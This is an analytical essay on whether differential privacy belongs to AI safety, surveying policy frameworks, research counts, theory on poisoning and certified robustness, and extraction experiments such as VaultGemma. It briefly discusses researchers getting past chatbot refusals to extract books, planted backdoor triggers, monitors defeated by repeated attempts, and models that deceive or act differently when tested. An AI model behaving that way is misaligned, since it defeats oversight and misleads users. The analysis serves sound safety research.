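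NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" as separate items. The other five are valid and reliable, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and fair with harmful bias managed. The framework defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment, which is close to the industrial definition that Fearnley and Habli start from. Leaking a phone number would usually not make a system unsafe under this definition.

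NIST's framework treats safety and privacy as separate characteristics of trustworthiness and does not rank safety above privacy. Its passage on privacy refers to privacy-enhancing technologies but does not name differential privacy. It warns that such techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which may affect fairness. An organisation that follows the framework therefore has to weigh private training against other characteristics.

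President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI covered safety and security in one section and privacy in another. The privacy section gave NIST a year to write guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate differential privacy guarantees, including those for AI. The order made differential privacy part of what the government presented as a safe AI programme, but did not classify it as a safety technique.

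President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST still completed its guidelines on differential privacy that March. The revocation changed government policy without changing the method, which is why a political document is weak evidence about which field a technique belongs to.

Benchmarks turn a definition of safety into a test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. It covers twelve categories of hazard, including privacy, violent crime, hate, suicide and self-harm, and weapons capable of mass casualties.

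AILuminate tests a model by sending it prompts and grading its answers. A model that has memorised a phone number can therefore pass if it declines to reveal it. Training with differential privacy doesn't guarantee a pass, because the model may still help a user find somebody's home address. The benchmark is evidence that people who build safety tests regard privacy violations as unsafe behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether they regard differentially private training as the remedy.

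The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

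Privacy isn't one of the four systemic risks, but it can still enter the assessment. Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and EU law counts data protection as a fundamental right. A systemic risk has to be large in scale, so a model that leaked one phone number would not qualify, but one that exposed millions of medical records might. The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation in force, so the EU has less need to cover ordinary leaks in a safety chapter than a country without a general privacy law would.

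### Chinese frameworks

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese document can cover both without distinguishing them. Writers can be more precise by adding another word. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on governing AI safety from the Chinese state institute CAICT, contrasts AI *anquan* with network *anquan* (cybersecurity) and data *anquan* (data security). It describes AI's risks as harder to test for and its defences as less mature.

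TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the clearest example of a document that treats privacy as part of safety. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drew up the framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator and released it in September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

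TC260's framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its application, and wider secondary effects such as disruption to society. The inherent risks include leakage of personal data, data poisoning and poor labelling. The framework explains leakage much as memorisation research does. Sensitive information from the training data is hidden in the model's parameters and can come out through manipulative prompts, malicious attacks, or a failure to make the model "forget" it.

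Two other items on that list relate to differential privacy. The first is that attackers may use artificial data to reconstruct the original records, a concern the first International AI Safety Report also raised. Differential privacy can help here if the developer uses it to train the generator. The second is that a model may output inaccurate personal information and so harm the person concerned. Differential privacy does not protect against this, because a model can invent a criminal record for someone who was never in its training data.

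The application risks in TC260's framework include problems with the memory of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent may store sensitive information for too long, or an attacker may steal it. Differentially private training does not protect information an agent stores after training, so the framework's concept of privacy, like that of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, is much broader than what the technique covers.

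The framework is weaker evidence for a wide definition of safety than it first appears, because its category of inherent risks is broad enough to include foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A draft Chinese standard on training data uses the word even more broadly. According to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the draft's idea of safety and security covers physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. Someone who cites Chinese usage to show that privacy is part of safety would have to explain why the same usage does not make censorship part of it.

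Chinese officials also sometimes describe privacy as a neighbouring field. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a broadcaster's report on the framework's priorities, Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's data and technology centre describes complex risks where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection, and says that the compliance rules and technical tools for these areas need strengthening. Similarly, a presentation by an assistant commissioner at Hong Kong's privacy regulator, 賴 (2025), *AI治理* ("AI Governance"), calls the protection of personal data an important part of AI governance. It cites China's 2023 global initiative on AI governance, which calls for privacy safeguards in both the development and the use of AI.

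None of this requires developers to use private training. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reposted television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies, even though it is not binding law. TC260's separate ethics and safety guidelines from May 2026 also cover personal information, but they create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

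### Company frameworks for frontier models

Many AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions they plan to use as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Most frameworks set thresholds that require the company to add specified protections if a model can do a specified dangerous thing.

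The 2025 safety frameworks from the three best-known AI developers had no threshold for leaking personal data. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

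Such a threshold would have been out of place in OpenAI's version, which dealt with severe harm, for example the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Almost no privacy breach would reach that level. The company's procedure follows the catastrophic conception of safety, which also leaves out many other harms, including most fraud and discrimination.

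When these frameworks address confidentiality, they mainly mean that of the model itself. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer has to stop thieves from copying its parameters. Private training does not help, because a thief who copies a privately trained model still gets all its capabilities.

A company may also work on privacy outside its safety framework. Google trained *VaultGemma*, but its frontier safety framework does not cover training-data privacy. The frameworks are good evidence of what leading developers treat as grounds for delaying a release or adding special protections, but poor evidence of everything those developers do to prevent harm, and worse evidence of what they should do.

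An international review by Qiao and colleagues, written for the World Internet Conference in November 2026, has a similar emphasis. It sorts frontier risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social and structural effects, and catastrophic and existential risks. Privacy appears as something that misuse can damage. One example is a series of scams in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and obtain sensitive information. Such a scam leaks no training records, so it would work just as well with a model trained with differential privacy.

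The table below brings these documents together. Its last column refers only to the part of each document that lists risks or deals with privacy.

| Document | Date | Where it places privacy | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Outside "safe", as a separate part of trustworthiness | Not named |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | In its own section of an order on safe AI | Named, with a request for guidelines |
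| AILuminate benchmark | December 2024 | Inside safety, as one of twelve hazards | Not named |
| First International AI Safety Report (Bengio) | January 2025 | Inside safety, as a systemic risk | Named, with its limits |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks | 2025 versions | Outside the capabilities they track | Not named |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | July 2025 | Outside the four named risks, but can enter through fundamental rights | Not named |
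| Second International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 | Outside its scope of emerging risks | No section on privacy methods |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (TC260) | September 2026 | Inside safety, as an inherent risk | Not named |
| World Internet Conference report (Qiao and colleagues) | November 2026 | A harm that misuse can cause | Not named |

A document's purpose predicts its treatment of privacy better than its country or date does. Documents that survey the full range of AI risks tend to include privacy, while those that set out when a powerful model needs special precautions tend to leave it out. Both kinds use the word "safety". The documents that mention differential privacy are a scientific survey that covers technical methods and an order that commissioned work on the technique. Its absence from a list of hazards means little, because such lists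 seldom include remedies.

### Counts of research papers

Official documents reflect decisions by committees. Counting published papers is another way to find out what safety researchers work on, but the results also depend on a decision, because whoever does the counting first has to choose what to search for.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in three databases. They divided technical AI safety into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling a system in operation), and put "AI privacy" under assurance. They found that work on privacy and fairness grew slightly, while work on explaining models' decisions and on defending models against adversarial inputs grew strongly.

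This shows that some researchers regarded privacy as a branch of technical safety by 2020, but the count is not evidence for that classification, because Juric and colleagues chose the topics in advance. Their privacy search required "privacy" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords, but no mention of safety. It could therefore include an article about privacy law and miss one on private training that used only the term "machine learning".

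Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) built the categories in *AI Safety for Everyone* largely from the papers they found. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. This gave 2,666 results, and they added 117 more by following the citations of influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The others covered lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, weak control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks, changing conditions, and undesirable behaviour such as resisting correction.

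None of the eight categories is privacy, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention privacy violations under two of them, lack of monitoring and misspecified systems. Under the second, they attribute the violations to inadequate ethical management of data. Privacy has no category of its own partly because they adapted the categories from an earlier DeepMind scheme.

The reviewers' method also made privacy research hard to find. A paper titled "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" would appear in the database search only if its abstract or keywords also contained one of the three safety words. The reviewers then excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, so a paper whose only stated motivation was protecting patients' records would have been excluded. The review therefore measures how often self-described safety research deals with privacy, not how much privacy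 research prevents harm and would count as safety research under the harm-based definition.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do highlight one privacy-related method, machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. An unlearning paper is one of their two representative examples for misspecified systems. Differential privacy has a closely related aim, but it limits each record's influence during training. If unlearning counts as safety research, there seems to be little reason to exclude differential privacy.

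## Theory: what the guarantee implies beyond privacy, and where it stops

The inequality that defines differential privacy applies to any record and any outcome, whether or not they involve people or secrets. A record could be a document that an attacker planted, and an outcome could be a model that responds to a hidden trigger. The same mathematics therefore has consequences for safety goals other than privacy, and it also shows the limits of those consequences.

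### Several copies of one text

The guarantee for one record extends to several records, but it weakens quickly. Suppose a text appears in two training sequences. Removing the first copy changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ, and removing the second copy can do the same again. Chaining the two inequalities gives

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) × δ

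where D″ is the dataset without either copy. With k copies, the exponent becomes kε and there are k terms containing δ, the largest of which is e^((k−1)ε) × δ. Counting every term as if it were the largest gives the usual formula for group privacy: a procedure that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record is (kε, k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ)-differentially private for k records.

Repeated text is common in training data. According to *VaultGemma*, Google included documents from most sources fewer than three times, but some could appear up to seven times. The stated guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. The table below applies the group formula to the model's ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the first row is Google's figure; the others are calculated from it.

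| Copies of the text | ε for the group | Largest likelihood ratio (e^ε) | δ for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.00013 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.07 |
| 11 | 22 | 3.6 billion | 0.59 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 4.7 |

A δ of 1 or more permits any outcome, so the formula guarantees nothing for twelve or more copies. Adding up the δ terms exactly moves this cut-off to thirteen copies. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) quotes a slightly looser formula from earlier work that moves it to eleven.

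The protection is weak well before that point. If a phone number appears in one sequence, the chance that the model recites it on a given try is below one in a billion. With seven copies, the upper limit on that chance is about one in 7,000, and the limit on the chance of seeing the number at least once in ten thousand tries exceeds 100%. The theorem therefore no longer rules out the model reciting the number, but that doesn't mean it would, and Google's own tests detected no memorised text.

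Ganesh shows how to calculate a group's privacy loss more tightly. DP-SGD draws each record at random, so most batches contain few or none of the k copies. Instead of scaling up the final ε and δ, Ganesh's method calculates the privacy loss at each step from the probability of drawing each possible number of copies. The result is exact for an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model. The method also avoids a numerical problem in existing software. For a run of 2,000 steps that each sample 1% of the data, with a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returns an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

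Ganesh uses k times the single-record ε as a lower bound on the true ε for a group of k records at the same δ. For seven copies of a record in VaultGemma's training data, a tighter calculation could therefore reduce δ, but ε would still be at least 14.

A developer can do more by removing duplicates before training, or by treating all copies of a document as one record. Exact copies are easy to find, but it is hard to find the same fact stated in different words. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal list variants of differential privacy for correlated records. The strongest variant on their list, "free-lunch privacy", makes the output useless.

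### Planted records

The relevant records in a data poisoning attack are the attacker's own. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a limit on what such an attacker can achieve. They assume the attacker knows the whole training set and the training algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will draw.

The attacker gives every possible model a score of zero or more, which measures how far the model falls short of the attacker's aim. For example, the score might be 0 if a secret trigger phrase works and 1 if it doesn't. The attacker then changes up to k records to make the expected score as low as possible. Ma and colleagues show that if training is differentially private with δ = 0, the expected score cannot fall below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data.

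The proof starts from the fact that "the model's cost is above 0.3" is an outcome like any other, so its probability on clean data is at most e^ε times its probability after the attacker changes one record. The same bound holds for every threshold. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all thresholds, so it has the same bound. Repeating the argument for each of the k changed records gives the factor e^(−kε).

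A second version of the theorem limits the attacker's gains. If a trigger phrase would work by chance in one in a million clean training runs, k planted records can raise that to at most e^(kε) in a million.

Whether these limits are useful depends on k times ε. With 50 planted records and ε = 0.01, the product is 0.5, so the attacker's expected cost stays at 61% or more of its original value and the trigger's chance of working rises to at most 1.6 in a million. With 250 planted records and ε = 2, the product is 500. The corresponding factor, e^500, has 218 digits, so the limits are too loose to rule out any outcome.

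The second case is closer to how developers train language models. In a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, the size of VaultGemma's, 250 sequences are about one in 50 million. To limit the effect of 250 planted records to a factor of two, a developer would need an ε of about 0.0028, roughly 700 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

A δ above zero weakens the result further. Ma and colleagues show that a finite number of records might then reduce the attacker's cost to zero, which is impossible when δ is zero. At VaultGemma's settings, thirteen records are enough for the bound to permit complete success, even for an attack that would always fail without them. Real attacks may achieve much less than the bound allows, as those in Ma and colleagues' experiments did.

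A larger privacy unit would help more than a slightly smaller ε. If everything from one website counts as a single record, an attacker who plants 250 pages on that site has changed only one record, and at ε = 2 the limit is a factor of 7.4. The attacker could spread the pages over many sites, but that takes more effort and may be easier to notice.

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also note that participants gain little by misreporting their data, because no single participant can change the outcome much. This could matter for any system that learns from users' ratings, but again only if ε is small and each user counts as one record.

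### Pixels in place of records

Adversarial robustness depends on how a trained model handles hostile inputs, and DP-SGD gives no guarantee about that. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applies the definition of differential privacy in another way, treating a single image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two "neighbouring databases" are then two versions of the image that differ by an attack of limited size, and the outcome is the set of scores the model gives to the possible labels.

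To classify an image, the PixelDP system runs the network many times, adding fresh random noise inside it each time, and averages the scores. The noise goes in early, often right after the first layer, so the post-processing rule extends the guarantee to all the later layers, however complicated they are.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the inequality limits how far an attack can move each average. If the top label has an average score of s, an attack within the size limit cannot push it below (s − δ) / e^ε. If its closest rival scores r, the attack cannot push the rival above e^ε × r + δ. The top label is therefore certain to stay on top if

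s > e^(2ε) × r + (1 + e^ε) × δ

In an invented example with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a photograph of a stop sign gets an average score of 0.80 for "stop" and 0.15 for "yield". The right side of the inequality is 0.43, which is less than 0.80, so PixelDP certifies the answer. No permitted attack can lower the average score for "stop" below about 0.48 or raise the one for "yield" above about 0.26.

In a second photograph, taken in fog, "stop" scores 0.60 and "yield" 0.30. The right side is now 0.84, so PixelDP issues no certificate. An attack might lower "stop" to 0.36 and raise "yield" to 0.50. Without an attack, the model still answers "stop". It may also withstand every attack on this image, but this isn't guaranteed.

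Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on ImageNet with a large network that had 77.5% accuracy without protection. PixelDP reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and its answers were both correct and certified for 60% of the test images. Certifying one image typically took about 300 runs of the network and 42 times the usual computing time.

However, the certificate covered only very small attacks. Their maximum size was 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over one of these images, an attack of that size changes each value by about 0.0002, much less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A sticker that turned a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white would be more than a hundred times the maximum size.

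PixelDP's best-known successor, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise directly to the input, takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies, and uses a tighter proof to certify robustness to larger changes. Both methods need a meaningful measure of an attack's size, which is hard to define for prompts because someone trying to get around a chatbot's refusals can rewrite every word of a request while keeping its meaning.

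PixelDP uses the mathematics of differential privacy but does not protect anyone's data. Lecuyer and colleagues say that their training method does not make the training data private, and that private training does not necessarily produce a model with PixelDP's robustness. A developer who wants both properties has to build in both, which is the aim of the method in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019). PixelDP is good evidence that the theory is useful for robustness, but it does not show that a model trained with DP-SGD resists hostile inputs.

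### Overfitting and rare cases

A model overfits if it performs much better on its training examples than on new ones. Differential privacy limits overfitting, because a model that barely depends on any one training example cannot do much better on that example than on a new one.

Feldman (2019) makes this precise in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* by measuring how far a model memorises the label of a training example, such as "plane" for a photograph. The measure is the probability that a model trained with the example labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. On average, this difference equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data.

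Differentially private training limits how much training on an example can raise a model's chance of labeling it correctly. Suppose there are ten labels and a model trained without a certain photograph would label it correctly 10% of the time. Ignoring δ, adding the photograph to the training data can raise this to at most 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2.

Less overfitting does not mean higher accuracy. Feldman cites a test on photographs of house numbers in which a model reached 82.7% accuracy when trained with differential privacy and 92.8% without it. Better techniques may narrow such gaps, but Feldman argues that some loss is unavoidable because real data contain many rare kinds of case.

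Bird photographs, for instance, show many species from different angles, in flight or half hidden by leaves. In a dataset of n photographs, many of these combinations appear exactly once. Some are outliers so rare that learning them brings almost no benefit. Others each make up about one in n of all cases, and together they are common enough to matter. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise the labels of both to avoid missing the useful ones.

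Feldman proved that a model's expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for every one-off training example the model gets wrong, where τ is the expected frequency of a kind of case that appeared once in the data. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 photographs and 50,000 kinds of case. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, so about 17% of the photographs are one-offs. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that does not fit the one-offs has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

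This loss of accuracy is greater for small groups. Feldman compares two groups that each have 5,000 kinds of case, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Limiting memorisation to the level that corresponds to ε ≈ 1.8 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. The smaller group is affected more because one-off examples, which private training obscures, make up a larger share of its data.

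Losing accuracy on rare cases weakens the case for counting differential privacy as a safety technique, since rare cases often matter most for safety. A system that recognises common tumours but misses unusual ones can cause serious harm, even if its average accuracy is good. Collecting more examples of rare cases reduces the conflict between privacy and accuracy. Feldman also suggests using a weaker privacy setting for some groups, but people in those groups would then get less protection in exchange for better accuracy.

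The theory is limited to memorising labels, and memorising that an odd photograph shows a plane is very different from memorising a stranger's phone number. It also assumes that the model cannot work out the label of a rare case from the rest of the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how well such results apply to more typical datasets.

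Other work suggests that models do benefit from memorising. Feldman reports that in later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly reduced the resulting models' accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, nobody has shown that a useful chatbot needs to memorise phone numbers, and a developer can delete those while keeping the rest of the rare data.

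### What no useful ε constrains

If ε and δ were both zero, the model would learn nothing from its data, harmful or otherwise. Any setting that leaves the model useful also lets it learn facts about the population. Suppose a hospital's model shows that smoking causes heart disease, and an insurer who knows that Jane Smith smokes raises her premium. She is worse off even though the guarantee holds, because the model would have shown the same thing without her record.

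A privately trained model can learn such facts through repetition. In experiments with Wikipedia articles, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* found that a fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it at all. The inequality doesn't determine whether a model that hasn't learned a fact will answer "I don't know" or make something up.

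Differential privacy also does not limit what a model can infer from a prompt. If someone pastes in a stranger's anonymous posts and asks where the writer lives, the model may work it out from a remark about a tram line and a local word for bread rolls. The personal information is in the prompt and the model needs only general knowledge to interpret it, so it doesn't matter whether the writer was in the training data.

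The guarantee also does not make a model's goals good or bad. It compares two training runs whose data differ by one record, and the model can deceive its users after both runs. The inequality implies that bad behaviour with broad causes will persist when one record is removed. If 99% of training runs on some dataset produce a deceptive model, then at ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, at least 98.8% of runs will still produce one after the developer removes any one record. Differential privacy can limit how much one person's feedback shapes a model's behaviour, but developers cannot use it to determine whether everyone's feedback together rewards the right thing.

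The limit does not cover harmful knowledge that appears in many documents, for the same reason that it does not cover a phone number in twelve advertisements. If a hundred web pages explain how to make a poison, a model trained at ε = 2 can learn the method from them. If only one page explains it, private training makes the model unlikely to reproduce the method, unless the model can piece it together from other sources. But a developer who knows about that page can delete it instead, which avoids adding noise to everything else the model learns.

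### Proofs and tests in a safety case

The main attraction of differential privacy for safety work is that its guarantee covers every attacker, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet, whereas tests cover only what the testers tried. Lecuyer and colleagues note that most adversarial robustness defences without a proof have failed, some within months of publication, because attackers found new methods. A PixelDP certificate holds whatever method the attacker uses, as long as the attack stays within the certified size.

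Claims about alignment rest mainly on tests, because there is no accepted mathematical definition of "does what its users intend" that a developer could prove a large model meets. If a model deceives nobody in 10,000 randomly chosen test conversations, we can be 95% confident that it deceives people in fewer than about 0.03% of similar conversations. But this is little evidence about different situations, or about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

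Monitoring is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. With differential privacy, querying the finished model doesn't increase ε, no matter how many queries an attacker makes.

However, a proof applies to an idealised algorithm, and the software may not match it. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a flaw in many implementations that checking the mathematics would not reveal, because it comes from the way computers store decimal numbers. The noise-generating code can produce some values but not others very close to them, and an attacker can use these gaps to break the guarantee with a few queries.

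Tests can expose such mistakes. If a developer's own membership inference attack reliably does better than the stated ε and δ allow, there must be an error in the code or in the calculation of ε. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, since a better one might succeed.

A valid proof can also be too loose to be informative. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a June 2026 article from the European health research project SYNTHIA, describes a setting in which the standard conversion from ε gives a maximum risk of 99%. A more precise analysis of the same noise gives a maximum of 26%. Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro, the researchers interviewed, add that even an ε of 100 often limits practical attacks well in tests.

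The proven bound is thus an upper limit on the risk, and the success rate of the best known attack is a lower limit. For a text that appears once in VaultGemma's training data, the upper limit is low enough to be reassuring on its own. It is very high for a text that appears seven times, so confidence in that case has to come mostly from Google's failed attempts to extract memorised text.

In a safety case, differential privacy could support a narrow claim, such as "nobody can learn much from this model about any sequence that appears only once in its training data". The developer would have to state ε, δ and the privacy unit, show that the software matches the proof, and report how often text repeats. If each contributor's data counted as one record and ε were small enough, the proof could also support a claim that no single contributor can sabotage the model.

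A claim that the model will not deceive its users or help someone build a weapon needs other evidence: tests in realistic conditions, monitoring after release, and limits on what the model can do if both fail. A small ε does not support that claim, and good results on deception tests do not show that the model won't leak medical records.

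## Experiments on leakage: models trained with and without differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one training record, but many models might reveal little even without it. Researchers test whether it prevents leaks in practice by giving models trained with and without it the start of a passage from their training data, then counting how often each model reproduces the rest.

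### What ordinary models reproduce

The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The model chooses the most likely token at each step, so it produces only one continuation per passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public. The model completed 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages exactly.

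They argue that this figure is too low. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so a passage that doesn't come out on the first attempt may come out on the tenth, and a copy with one comma missing reveals as much as a perfect one. The rate rose to 2.57% when they counted every passage the model would reproduce at least once in a thousand attempts, allowing up to five changed tokens. The amount a model can reproduce also depends on its size. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, could reproduce 240 of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby*, and the largest, with 70 billion, could reproduce 4,324.

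A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the wording is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written later. When the model had to supply 10 tokens, it completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later ones, and the researchers found matching text for that one in the training data.

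Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters meant to stop them from reciting protected text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a request to continue the text, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their refusals. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and all four models are now old.

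Famous novels exist in many copies online, so these results are weak evidence about the risk to someone whose phone number appears once. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test involving personal data, in which GPT-J-6B, an older open model, was given 5,000 prompts, each consisting only of a blank email header. The replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron company emails in the model's training data.

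Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a method for extracting training text from language models in 2021, and Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted some from ChatGPT in 2023. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and warns that these are averages for particular models and methods. A leakage rate is also hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers chose the text.

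### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, is the main test of whether training with differential privacy from scratch prevents such leaks. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as the largest Gemma 2 model, with the same filters for personal information. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

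Training ran on 2,048 of Google's AI chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, so the model saw each sequence about four times on average.

The researchers then ran the usual 50-token test on roughly a million passages from the training data. *VaultGemma* reports that they detected no memorisation, even when they accepted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. If there were no matches, the true rate for randomly chosen passages is probably below about three in a million. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some training text, although each generation reproduced less than the one before. VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design, so later improvements cannot explain its result.

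The cost was a much less capable model. The table below gives scores in percent on some standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
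| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This seems fair as an average, although VaultGemma is well behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. Google's report does not include the cleaner comparison, with a model of the same size and design trained on the same data without differential privacy.

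The largest loss is in factual knowledge. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports an experiment in which models wrote encyclopedia articles and each claim was checked against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 even though it had probably trained on Wikipedia's articles on these topics, which date from after 2020 and so could not have been in GPT-2's training data.

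Google described VaultGemma on its model card as the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, as far as it knew at the time of release. A larger one may have appeared since, but researchers were still using VaultGemma as their example of such a model in November 2026. VaultGemma is a base model, which means Google did not train it to follow instructions or hold conversations.

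### Why private training costs so much

Google chose VaultGemma's size and batch size using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources that go into it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues derived the first version of these laws in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They could predict a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise in the averaged gradient.

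Larger batches lower this ratio, but only up to a point. With a fixed dataset, a larger batch includes each record more often, which increases the privacy loss, so the algorithm must add more noise to keep ε the same. Eventually the extra noise cancels most of the benefit. To lower the ratio much further, the developer needs more data or has to accept a larger ε.

Extra computing power therefore stops helping far earlier than in ordinary training. In one of McKenna and colleagues' examples, with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the benefit levels off at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, with a model of only 114 million parameters. Training a billion-parameter model well might take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

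VaultGemma is about that size, yet its ε is only 2, partly because the privacy unit is a sequence and 13 trillion tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences. If Google had protected each person instead, it would have had far fewer units and needed more noise or a larger ε.

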